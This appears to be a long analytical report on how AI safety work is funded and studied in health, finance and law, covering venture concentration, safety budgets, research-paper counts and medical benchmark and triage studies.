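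Small AI safety companies may later struggle to find investors because venture capital is concentrated in large funds. According to NVCA (2026), American venture funds raised $108.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and funds of $500 million or more took 78.1% of it. Only 81 first-time funds finished raising money, and they collected about 4.5% of the total. A fund with billions to invest has little reason to spend time on a $3 million round for a company that audits hospital software. Small specialist funds are more natural backers, but they are struggling to raise money.

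### Funding for health, legal and financial AI

Health has the best figures of the three sectors. Rock Health's *H1 2026 funding and market overview* (2026) reports $7.4 billion in funding for American digital health companies across 244 deals in the first half of 2026, up from $6.4 billion across 245 deals a year earlier. *Rock Health Q3 2026 Market Update* (Pennic, 2026) puts the total at $11.1 billion by the end of September. The annual pace is therefore $14.8 billion, compared with the $14.2 billion reported in Rock Health's *2025 year-end funding*.

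Digital health funding is growing by about 4% a year, while OpenAI and Anthropic raised three and a half times as much in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025. Their total for those six months was one and a half times the $140 billion of digital health investment covered by Rock Health's review of the past fifteen years.

Digital health also covers far more than AI products. Its best-funded areas this year were mental health and weight management, and the money for weight management mostly followed demand for drugs such as Ozempic. Rock Health used to report a separate figure for "AI-enabled" companies but dropped the label in 2026 because nearly every company now qualifies, so it no longer provides a separate figure for investment in American health AI. Disclosed funding for AI scribes almost quadrupled in 2025, which suggests much faster growth in that part of the field.

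The money is also reaching fewer companies. *CB Insights Q2 2026 State of Digital Health Report* (Pennic, 2026) lists 228 deals for the second quarter, the fewest in over a decade. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company, raised $2.1 billion that quarter. In Rock Health's data, deals of $100 million or more took 45% of the money in the first half, up from 22% in 2024. A good test set costs about the same to build whether ten hospitals use the product or three hundred, so this concentration could help safety by letting large vendors spread that cost over more customers. But a health AI company that fails to raise a large round may have to sell its product with very little testing.

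For legal AI, there are figures for individual deals but no comparable total. Harvey, probably the best-known legal AI company, announced three rounds worth $760 million in 2025. Orbital, which automates property law, raised $60 million. Dina quotes the finance chief of Legora, a Swedish rival to Harvey, describing acquisitions as a deliberate way to build products faster. AI start-ups bought 195 other AI start-ups in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. A buyer inherits any gaps in the smaller company's testing.

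Investment in financial AI is even harder to count because the categories are so loose. PitchBook files both the payments company Stripe and Polymarket, where people bet on elections, under AI and financial technology. A "financial AI" total built from these labels would mostly measure companies whose products no bank uses to check loan files. The label "application" can also mislead. *GenAI funding falls in Q2 2026* (James, 2026) reports that generative AI "application" companies raised $217.7 billion in the first half of the year. At least $185 billion of that went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which the data provider, S&P, includes in the category.

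### Are investors avoiding what the developers might build?

An application builder might struggle to raise money if investors expect OpenAI to release the same product next year. Investors show some sign of this worry. James describes funding outside foundation models as stable, but adds that investors are cautious because the dominant companies keep releasing competing products. Rock Health sees signs that specialised health products are losing their advantage over general ones, and reports that investors now ask what a company has that "AI alone can't provide".

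There is less sign that investors have stopped funding products for particular industries. PitchBook's *A Fork in the Road* (2025) found that general-purpose platforms took far more money than these products, but that the number of deals for industry products was accelerating. Nisha Dua, an investor interviewed in the PitchBook-NVCA report, complains that many venture firms are still investing heavily in "wrappers", thin products built around someone else's model. If investors were abandoning industry products, the companies that make wrappers would be the first to lose funding.

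Competition from foundation model developers might lead companies and investors to fund some safety work. In mental health, where many people already confide in general chatbots, Rock Health reports that investors are backing products with clinicians in charge and outside safety evaluations. Its examples are Jimini Health, which raised $17 million, and The Path, which raised $14.3 million. Abridge has similarly signed up a diabetes association and a society of family doctors to help with clinical validation. A company that can't build a better model than a developer can try to compete by offering better evidence. However, these are only a few examples involving small sums, and announcing a partnership doesn't show how a product performs in tests.

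### What anyone spends on safety

Nobody has established what share of AI investment usually goes to safety, so safety spending cannot be estimated from investment figures. Developers publish very little about what they spend on it. OpenAI came closest to making a commitment that outsiders could check. In July 2023, it promised a team working on the control of superhuman AI one fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. It broke up the team in May 2024 without publishing how much the team had used.

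OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, so they should eventually publish fuller accounts. These may reveal little about safety budgets, because American accounting rules require a company to report its research and development spending but not how much of it went to safety. Safety spending is also hard to separate from other spending. When physicians grade a model's medical answers and the developer trains on the grades, the model becomes both safer and easier to sell to hospitals. A company could report a safety budget several times larger or smaller depending on how it allocates the cost of such work.

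Grant-makers are more open about their spending. Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a large American funder of AI safety research, planned in early 2025 to give about $40 million through one call for technical proposals. That July, Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. These are single programmes, but they give an idea of the scale. The $40 million is less than 0.02 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic raised in six months, and not much more than the $31 million that Jimini Health and The Path raised together.

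In Britain, at least, public money for testing medical AI is not obviously smaller than public money for general AI safety. In 2020 the health service in England set up a £140 million award scheme to test and evaluate AI products over several years, many times the size of the British alignment fund. Much of that money went to getting products into use and measuring whether they worked, and only some to finding out how they fail. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, promised $25 billion in October 2025 for health and for making society resilient to AI. It didn't say how it would divide the money or when it would spend it, and curing diseases is different from checking medical software.

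The largest AI safety budgets may be inside banks and hospitals, where outsiders can't see them. JPMorgan Chase planned to spend about $18 billion on technology in 2025. Banks don't publish how much of their technology spending goes to validating and monitoring AI, but a hypothetical 0.1% would be $18 million a year at JPMorgan alone, close to the size of Britain's alignment fund. Banks include model validation in the cost of risk management, and hospitals' spending on testing is part of the salaries of doctors and IT staff who also do other work. Law firms, most of which are private partnerships, disclose even less.

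Nobody knows the total that developers spend on safety, that application builders spend on domain evaluation, or that deployers in any of the three sectors spend on local evaluation and monitoring. The growth claim compares two quantities, and only the spending on models has been reliably counted. The claim is probably still true, because money going to the two largest developers more than tripled, and few hospital or bank departments can triple their budgets in a year. But that is a guess based on how institutions behave, and some departments could triple a budget that started small. For example, a hospital that had one person checking AI in 2025 and has four now has expanded that work by a larger factor than OpenAI's fundraising grew.

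### Why good evaluations earn so little

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 hospitals are considering buying the same AI scribe. A thorough independent test would cost $300,000 and have a one in four chance of finding a serious flaw. Finding it would save each hospital and its patients $20,000. The test is therefore worth an average of $5,000 to each hospital and its patients, or $1 million in total, so somebody should do it. But no hospital would pay $300,000 to gain $5,000.

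The hospitals could split the bill for $1,500 each, but any one of them would save money by letting the other 199 pay and reading the results afterwards. The evaluator could try to keep the results secret and sell them to one hospital at a time, but a hospital can't judge what a finding is worth until it has seen it, and then it no longer needs to buy it. Secrecy would also leave patients at hospitals that didn't buy the results exposed to a known flaw.

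That leaves the vendor as the most likely customer, since it has the money and gains directly from a good result. Bad results provide most of the value to everyone else, but the vendor gains much less from them and may have the right to keep the report private. An evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw therefore earns the same fee as one who finds nothing, and may lose the next contract.

Computer security has partly solved this problem. Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders more for reporting more dangerous flaws. These work because the company can usually reproduce a reported flaw in an afternoon and see at once how bad it is. An AI scribe that sometimes turns "stop" into "continue" is harder to handle this way, because the finder needs real consultations, which are confidential, and a doctor to compare them with the notes. The vendor can then reply that a doctor would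 have caught the mistake. A bounty for medical errors might still work with simulated consultations, which protect privacy, although simulated patients speak more clearly than real ones.

#### Whether health insurers pay for evidence

Insurers could fix part of this by paying more for products with good evidence, and some do. In 2020 Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, agreed to pay hospitals up to $1,040 extra when they used Viz.ai software that spots likely strokes on a scan and alerts a specialist. To qualify, the company had to show a substantial clinical improvement over existing care. Germany goes further for health apps that doctors prescribe. Insurers can pay for an app for a trial year while its maker gathers evidence, and if the maker can't show a benefit, the app normally comes off the list of covered apps.

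These schemes reward proof that a product helps patients, which is valuable but doesn't show that the product rarely goes wrong. They also tie payment to qualification, so the insurer pays nothing extra to a hospital that keeps checking a qualified product after the vendor changes its underlying model. American policy may also be moving towards speed. Stanford and colleagues' report summarises a proposal called RAPID, which would bring forward Medicare coverage for certain new devices by aligning it with the regulator's review.

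Scribes mostly fall outside such schemes. Medicare does not pay more for a visit when software writes the note, even if the software has been carefully tested. Hospitals buy scribes out of their own budgets and look for a return in saved doctors' time and fuller billing. Rock Health finds that health buyers increasingly demand a measurable return on investment and have little patience for failed projects. A vendor will probably sell more scribes if it spends its next $300,000 on proving that they save an hour a day rather than on counting wrong doses.

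### Where the next safety dollar should go

Suppose a charity has $1 million for AI safety. One could argue that it should spend nothing on medicine, finance or law, and instead fund work that nobody else will pay for. Hospitals, banks and law firms lose money when their products fail, and insurers and regulators also push them to make those products safer. Nobody has a comparable reason to pay for preventing a disaster that would hit everyone at once, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over a very capable AI system.

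The size of the stakes strengthens this argument. If $1 million of research lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people by one in a billion, it would save eight lives on average, before counting future generations. That would be cheap at $125,000 a life, and the required reduction in risk seems small. Better general models might also make AI scribes and loan software safer, if the improvements transfer well to those products.

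Nobody knows whether $1 million would reduce the risk by one in a billion, a thousand times that, or not at all. Testing AI scribes has a more certain result, since the charity would at least learn how often the notes are wrong. But that doesn't necessarily make the test a better use of the money, because a funder who insists on measurable results will never pay for protection against events that haven't happened yet, which could matter most.

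The claim that the sectors fund their own safety work is weaker. A hospital pays to avoid its own losses, and economic models of safety spending suggest that it will spend too little once patients bear even a modest amount of uncompensated harm. A hospital also has no reason to fund the $300,000 test that would help 199 others. A sector can therefore have a large safety budget and still leave some of its most useful safety work unfunded.

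Frontier developers are also natural funders of their own safety work. James puts Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of $44 billion by mid-May 2026, and one per cent of that would be $440 million, eleven times the Open Philanthropy call. The argument that charities should leave hospital software to hospitals, because hospitals have money and something to lose, would also leave frontier models to their developers. Defenders of charitable funding for frontier safety can correctly answer that a company's losses stop at bankruptcy, so it will underspend on preventing disasters that do far more damage than it could ever pay for. A patient could make the same complaint about a scribe vendor, though on a much smaller scale.

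Scale probably decides the question for a funder who thinks a catastrophe within a few years is a real possibility. That funder's $1 million is likely best spent on independent work on frontier risks, which developers have little reason to pay for and might not welcome. A funder who finds such a catastrophe very unlikely should look for shared tests of widely used sector products, with public results. Neither should pay a hospital to check its own AI scribe, or a developer to run tests it would have run anyway.

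Much of the money for safety work can't be moved between foundation models and sectors such as medicine or finance. A bank can't spend its validation budget on alignment research, and a health ministry's grants have to go to health. The few researchers who have the skills for either kind of work have more of a choice.

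## What published AI research studies

Published papers partly show what researchers choose when they could work on either foundation models or sector products. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted papers from leading AI companies and universities and found that very few dealt with medicine or finance. This result, which people often have in mind when they say that sector risks go unstudied, depends heavily on whose papers the team counted and how.

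### Five companies and six universities

The sample contains 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025. Each has an author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, or at one of six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). Strauss and colleagues found most of the papers by searching titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, an open research database, for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". They added papers from the OpenAI and Anthropic websites.

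To find the safety papers, the researchers first searched for words such as "safety", "bias", "evaluation" and "trust", which appeared in about half of the papers. They then used an OpenAI model to identify, from the titles and abstracts, which of these were about safety or reliability. That left 1,178 papers, which the model sorted into eight categories, including alignment, testing and evaluation, and ethics and bias.

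The figures for medicine and finance come from a separate keyword search. A paper counted as medical if its title or abstract mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, and as financial if it contained "finance" or "financial". Strauss and colleagues split credit for joint papers, so one with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. This reduced the sample to the equivalent of 3,578 academic and 1,527 corporate papers.

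| Area | Academic papers | Share of 3,578 | Corporate papers | Share of 1,527 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.3% |
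| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |
| All of these areas | 217 | 6% | 67 | 4% |

(The rows add up to slightly more than the totals, presumably because some papers belong to two areas.)

Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the financial ones also counted as safety research. That is about 16 medical and 8 financial safety papers from eleven institutions in more than five years. The 4% and 6% figures therefore overstate how common sector safety research was in this sample.

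### What the count misses

The keywords are narrow. A study of chatbots that give patients the wrong dose would not count as medical if its abstract mentioned patients and doctors but no hospitals or clinicians. Similarly, a paper on bank loans might never use the word "financial". If the medical search found only one in four relevant papers, the true shares would be about 6% for universities and 2.4% for companies. Universities would still be ahead, as long as the search missed the same proportion of papers from each group.

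Strauss and colleagues do not include law as one of their areas. They mention invented citations in court papers as an example of harm from AI, but they count a paper on legal AI only if it uses a word such as "hallucinations".

The sample also excludes most places where one would expect sector research. It has no banks, law firms or independent hospitals, and no universities beyond the six. It therefore leaves out UCSF, which piloted a monitoring programme for its AI scribe.

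Strauss and colleagues left out companies' system cards, the reports in which developers publish safety test results when they release a model. Their study would therefore include the physicians' review of 600,000 model outputs for OpenAI only if a separate paper described it. Companies may also be publishing less of their work. The number of papers they published fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which reportedly held back research for competitive reasons.

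The number of papers is also a poor measure of spending. Giving a chatbot a hundred exam questions might cost a few dollars, while an alignment experiment that involves training a large model can cost far more, and each can produce one paper. The counts for medicine and finance combine all five years, so they can't be used to test the growth and causal claims, which are about whether sector research grew or shrank as investment became more concentrated.

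### Why AI companies publish little on sector risks

Strauss and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that companies may lose customers or invite lawsuits and regulation if they publish evidence of harm from their own products. The other is a focus on existential risk, meaning catastrophes such as humanity losing control of AI. People who worry about this tend to see the model itself as the source of danger, so they study it in isolation and pay less attention to how hospitals or banks use it. Strauss and colleagues argue that this outlook spread from the companies to universities through research centres at Berkeley and Stanford.

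*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence for the commercial explanation. It reports on ten interviews with people at model developers. One interviewee said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Others said companies focus most on toxic content because it threatens their reputations.

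The same team scored 186 reports that developers had published with their models, giving each topic, such as bias, privacy or environmental costs, 0 to 3 points for detail. Developers averaged 0.77, against 2.64 for outside evaluations. This gap is probably exaggerated, because the team found the outside evaluations by searching for each topic, while a developer's report scored zero on every topic it skipped. Developers' reporting also declined over time, which is harder to attribute to the scoring method. Meta, for example, reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely in its most recent release.

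However, neither explanation fits the universities well. They have no chatbot sales to protect, yet only 1.5% of their papers were medical. Existential risk can't have been their main distraction either, since just 12% of their papers were about safety of any kind, compared with about 16% of corporate papers. It seems more likely to me that academic computer scientists prefer general methods, which interest more readers, and leave medicine to medical researchers.

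None of these explanations depends on concentrated investment, since fifty small developers would also have products to protect. Concentration could still matter through influence. Google DeepMind's papers received 69,453 citations, more than those of the top four universities combined, so a few companies may be shaping what everyone else studies. But the citation totals are unreliable. They omit about 13,000 citations to one OpenAI paper, a large gap given that OpenAI's recorded total was only 17,709. Corporate influence can also benefit a sector. The 9 corporate medical papers received 1,239 citations, compared with 880 for the 53 academic ones.

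### Thousands of medical studies, few with real patients

Concentrated investment has not stopped researchers from publishing a great deal about language models in medicine. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025, about 74 times the 62 medical papers in the Strauss count. The two counts cover different periods and use different definitions, but those differences are too small to explain the gap.

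Only 1,048 of the 4,609 studies, or 23%, used real patient data. The rest used simulated scenarios (1,857) or exam-style tasks (1,704). Nineteen of the studies with real patient data were prospective randomised trials, in which researchers randomly assign people or cases to the AI or to a comparison group and then track the results. OpenAI's models made up 65.7% of the models tested, which suggests that many studies examined a general chatbot rather than the products hospitals buy.

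At least a quarter of the studies had samples smaller than 30. If a scribe makes a dangerous mistake in one note out of fifty, someone who checks 30 notes has a better than even chance of seeing none.

Simulating patients hides other problems. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) points out that an actor reciting a prepared case doesn't behave like a patient who leaves out a symptom without knowing it matters.

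An earlier review by Bedi and colleagues covered 519 evaluations published up to early 2024 and found that only 5% used real patient data. According to the summary in *Large language models in healthcare quality management*, nearly all measured accuracy, but 15.8% looked at fairness, 4.6% at readiness for deployment and 1.2% at calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right). Prescriptions accounted for 0.2% of the tasks, or about one study.

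The size of the improvement from 5% to 23% between the two reviews is uncertain, because they may define real patient data differently and the periods they cover overlap. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, a review of a single specialty, found real patient data in 45 of 187 studies, or 24%, which is close to the later figure. Another 48 studies didn't describe their methods well enough to tell.

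*Large language models in medicine* (Omar, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2024) found 27 clinical trials of language models, 22 of them still under way, so more results are coming. But a trial can take longer than the six months' notice that OpenAI gives before retiring a model. Trials are good at showing whether a product helps, while an audit of several hundred scribe notes, like the one by Fox and colleagues, will usually reveal more about rare mistakes. The 19 trials are therefore only a small part of the relevant safety evidence.

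*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* has a broader scope and sorts 247 studies up to January 2025 into eleven areas, such as safety, fairness, privacy and security. That is still far more than the about 16 medical safety papers in the Strauss sample.

Medical AI has a shortage of realistic tests, which supports the claim that safety work lags, but the likely causes are practical. Tests are easier to build from exam questions, which are free and come with answers, than from patient records, which require permission, secure computers and clinicians with time to check the results. A university team would face these obstacles wherever venture capital went, although developers may make clinicians' time more expensive by hiring them to grade models.

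### Finance and law

Research on financial AI has also grown quickly. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, counted 36 papers on language models for finance at major AI venues in 2023 and 250 in 2025. Much of that increase may reflect the growth of AI research in general, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that foundation models have drawn researchers away from finance.

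Kong and colleagues are much more critical of how these papers test their systems. They reviewed 164 of them for five kinds of bias. One is look-ahead bias, in which a model uses information from the future. For example, a model trained on text from 2024 and asked to pick shares as if it were 2018 may choose well because its training text covers what happened next, and no investor could repeat the result. Only 26.8% of the papers acknowledged this problem. Two papers (1.2%) mentioned survivorship bias, which comes from leaving out companies that failed or disappeared.

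The other three biases are accepting a plausible story that the evidence doesn't support, rewarding confident answers over honest uncertainty, and ignoring the costs of trading and computing. No single bias came up in more than 28% of the papers.

These percentages don't show how many papers got their results wrong. A paper about extracting figures from company reports, for example, may have little need to discuss survivorship bias. The biases also matter most for investment and forecasting. A bank that uses AI to check loan files has to worry about misread incomes and unfair refusals, and the review has little on how often researchers test for those problems.

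Kong and colleagues also surveyed researchers and practitioners. Of the 50 who answered every required question, 74% said that ready-made evaluation tools were scarce or didn't exist. The sample is small, but the complaint is plausible because each bank would rather let another pay for a shared testing tool. A shared test of a hospital scribe has the same problem.

For law, the available counts are of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), not studies. *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers 15 benchmarks and 29 datasets, though only two people searched for them, and they warn that they may have missed some. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026) reports a growing number of benchmarks that combine many tasks.

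Existing legal benchmarks may not resemble legal work. *PLawBench* (2026) criticises them for separating tasks that depend on each other, such as finding the relevant statute and predicting the judgment. If its errors were independent, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time would get both right only 81% of the time, so good scores on separate tasks can hide a much higher failure rate on the whole job.

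### Who can see AI in use

Researchers could do more realistic studies if they had data from products in use, and Strauss and colleagues argue that the lack of this data is the main obstacle. Developers hold records of conversations, safety incidents and internal tests, while outsiders have to rely on press reports of incidents and a few collections of released chat logs. Even Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without exposing people's identities, covered the company's own app but not other businesses' products that use the model through the API, as many medical and legal products do.

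They propose giving outsiders tiered access to company data. Companies would provide event logs with privacy protections, records of how the system handled each request, and details of the model version. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies that shared data would receive some legal protection, much as American banks do when they report suspicious transactions.

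This would work better for general chatbots than for medicine, where only the hospital can see whether a doctor corrected a note and what happened to the patient. Dai and colleagues' review of Abridge's scribe used a hospital system's records, and such access may help medical researchers more than anything OpenAI could release. Confidentiality would be a serious obstacle in either case, and probably a greater one for law firms.

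Developers could still reveal much more about where their models end up. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked 13 developers against 100 disclosure indicators. On average, the companies met 25% of the indicators on usage data, 29% on impact (the products and customers that depend on a model) and 43% on monitoring after release, compared with 69% on acceptable use policies.

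IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, each met 86% of the impact indicators, while Anthropic and Google met 29% and OpenAI 14%. Wan and colleagues conclude that secrecy about downstream use is largely a company's choice. The average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two scores are hard to compare because 55 of the indicators were new and some of the others had become stricter.

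Earlier editions of the index covered the market sectors that developers' models affected. The 2025 edition instead covers items such as the five most important outside products that use the model and the five top business customers. A developer could meet both indicators without disclosing how many hospitals rely on its model, or for what. Without this information, it is hard to judge whether 1,048 studies with real patient data are many or few relative to the number of patients affected.

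## Tests of AI on medical, financial and legal work

If transfer is strong, new models should make fewer professional mistakes than old ones on the same test. In medicine, they do on at least some tests of written questions. It is much less clear that they do on tests that include patients, records and office routines.

### Newer models on the same medical tests

OpenAI built the best-known series of medical tests and runs its own models on it. For the first test, HealthBench, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped write 5,000 scenarios and 48,000 criteria for grading replies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The model being tested writes a reply, and another model, GPT-4.1, grades it.

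A later version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases in which clinicians ask the questions. About a third come from doctors who were trying to expose weaknesses, and the hardest conversations are over-represented by a factor of 3.5, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). A score of 60 therefore doesn't mean a model fails 40% of the time in ordinary use.

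OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores for three successive models on four versions of HealthBench. HealthBench Hard uses difficult cases, and HealthBench Consensus keeps only the criteria that several doctors agreed on.

| Test (score out of 100) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
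| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

Transfer looks strong in the first row of the table but absent in the last. OpenAI says HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, where grading errors hide any further improvement. It considers the Professional version more informative because gains there have predicted gains on its private tests. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the remaining 4.5% on the Consensus test could be either noise or mistakes that newer models keep making.

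The scores include a correction for length because a longer reply has more chances to satisfy a criterion. On HealthBench Professional, a model loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's shorter replies account for about 2 of its 13 points of improvement over GPT-5.5, and better content accounts for the rest.

Progress has also been uneven. Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)*, a page that collects published results, lists 46.2 for GPT-5, 45.9 for GPT-5.2 and 48.1 for GPT-5.4. Scores barely rose across these three successive releases, then rose by nearly 17 points over the next three. Doctors who wrote their own answers, with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7.

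Some of these gains come from targeted work rather than general progress. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes how the company used HealthBench and its work with physicians to improve ChatGPT's answers on health. Application builders in fields OpenAI cares less about shouldn't expect the same improvement.

The product built around a model also affects performance. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for doctors. That 11-point difference is nearly as large as the gain from replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol, two releases later. Google's agent for personal health questions also did better than the Gemini model alone, but 17% of its summaries still had safety gaps, according to *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026).

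#### An independent comparison

*InclusionMed* (2026), from an open research collaboration, tested 22 recent models on five medical benchmarks. The team started with 388 candidate benchmarks, of which only 104 came with enough material for anyone to rerun them directly. It dropped three tests of medical knowledge because the models' scores had bunched near the top. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that in September 2026 a model from the medical search company OpenEvidence became the first to score 100% on MedQA, a set of licensing exam questions.

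A perfect exam score may be weak evidence that a model is reasoning from the case. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) describes stress tests in which leading models still answered correctly after researchers removed information needed to answer the question. The same models could fail when the researchers slightly changed the wording.

The tests that InclusionMed kept are harder. One of them, CHI-Bench, gives the model 75 administrative jobs, such as getting an insurer's approval for a treatment. The model has to follow a handbook, use the right software tools and leave the correct records. The best two models completed 25.3% of these jobs, and GPT-6 Astra completed 16.0%.

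Newer models were not always better at paperwork. The success rate of xAI's Grok rose from 5.8% in version 4.3 to 24.9% in version 4.7. But the rate for OpenAI's low-cost Luna fell from 9.3% in the GPT-5.6 version to 4.4% in the GPT-6 version, although both scored 48.9 on medical reasoning. Luna's successes fell from about 21 to 10 in 225 attempts, so some of the drop could be chance. Still, a hospital supplier that upgraded to the newer Luna could have made its product worse at paperwork, and the reasoning score would not have shown it.

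A model can also rank high overall and score poorly on safety. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came sixth of the 22 on the overall index, just ahead of Grok 4.7. On the HealthBench Professional questions that the team tagged as safety and ethics, DeepSeek scored 21.0 and Grok scored 49.1. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on those questions among the top ten models, at 62.5. The gap between DeepSeek and Grok, despite their similar overall scores, suggests that general capability doesn't automatically make a model safe for medical use.

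PhysicianBench tests models on 100 cases in a simulated patient record system. Each case has about seven checkpoints, and a model must pass all of them, so small failures add up. The ten best models failed about 14% of checkpoints. If those failures were independent, a typical model would fail about six cases in ten. Clinical reasoning accounted for just over half of the failed checkpoints, partly because it was tested most often. The failure rate was highest for actions such as placing an order, at a median of 17.4%.

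### When patients ask the questions

None of the five InclusionMed benchmarks mainly tests how well a model helps patients, but the difference between a model's knowledge and its usefulness has been largest with patients. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with 1,298 British adults, run by a team based mostly at Oxford.

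Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants chose a response and named the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home, which was usually a search engine or a trusted website.

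When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group, which had no chatbot, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used one. People with a chatbot were right about what to do next in less than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

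In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, on average, compared with 95% when they were given the whole scenario. Some of that drop came from participants leaving out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out something important, and the participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16.

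The larger drop, from 69% to under 35%, came afterwards, because people often left the model's correct suggestion out of their final answer. Choosing was hard because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were right. The models also made mistakes. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

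The study can't show how badly patients fare with a chatbot today. Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now obsolete. Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms and at making one clear recommendation. The participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and someone with a real headache might read the reply more carefully.

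Its findings about testing methods are more likely to last. The researchers also gave the models exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases a model scored over 80% on these while the people using it scored below 20%. They then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than the real participants did, and their results didn't predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

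*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests start with a case somebody has already organized, whereas a doctor spends much of a consultation finding out what the case is. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A test that starts with a tidy summary skips this work but still gives the model credit for it.

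A model could prevent some of these human errors by asking questions. A patient who forgets to mention a stiff neck will mention it if asked. But a developer that measures progress with cases that already include the relevant details has little reason to train a model to ask.

### How urgent is it? The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 as a consumer product, so a test of it covers more than the model. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) asked the product how soon a patient should seek care. The team, mostly from the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York, wrote 30 cases in two versions, one with symptoms only and one that added test results. They obtained 960 responses by varying details such as the patient's race and whether a relative had played down the symptoms.

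In 52% of emergencies, the product sent the patient to a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of to an emergency department. Of the patients who could have stayed at home, it sent 65% to a doctor. A banner offering help to suicidal patients appeared unpredictably. For one man who had thought about taking pills, it appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt gave only his symptoms, and in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results.

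The 52% figure comes from only four of the 60 vignettes, the ones that were clear emergencies. They described just two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The product made no such errors in an additional check of 128 responses on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. It seems to recognise textbook emergencies but miss those in which a patient is getting worse while still talking normally.

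Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, suspected that the question format contributed to the triage failures. The original prompt instructed ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters and not to ask questions. They ran the 60 vignettes through six general models, but without the 16 variations and without ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in Australia.

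| How the models received and answered the four emergency vignettes | Rated too low in urgency |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 17% |
| Patient's own words, free answer | 50% |
| Patient's own words, answer by letter | 21% |

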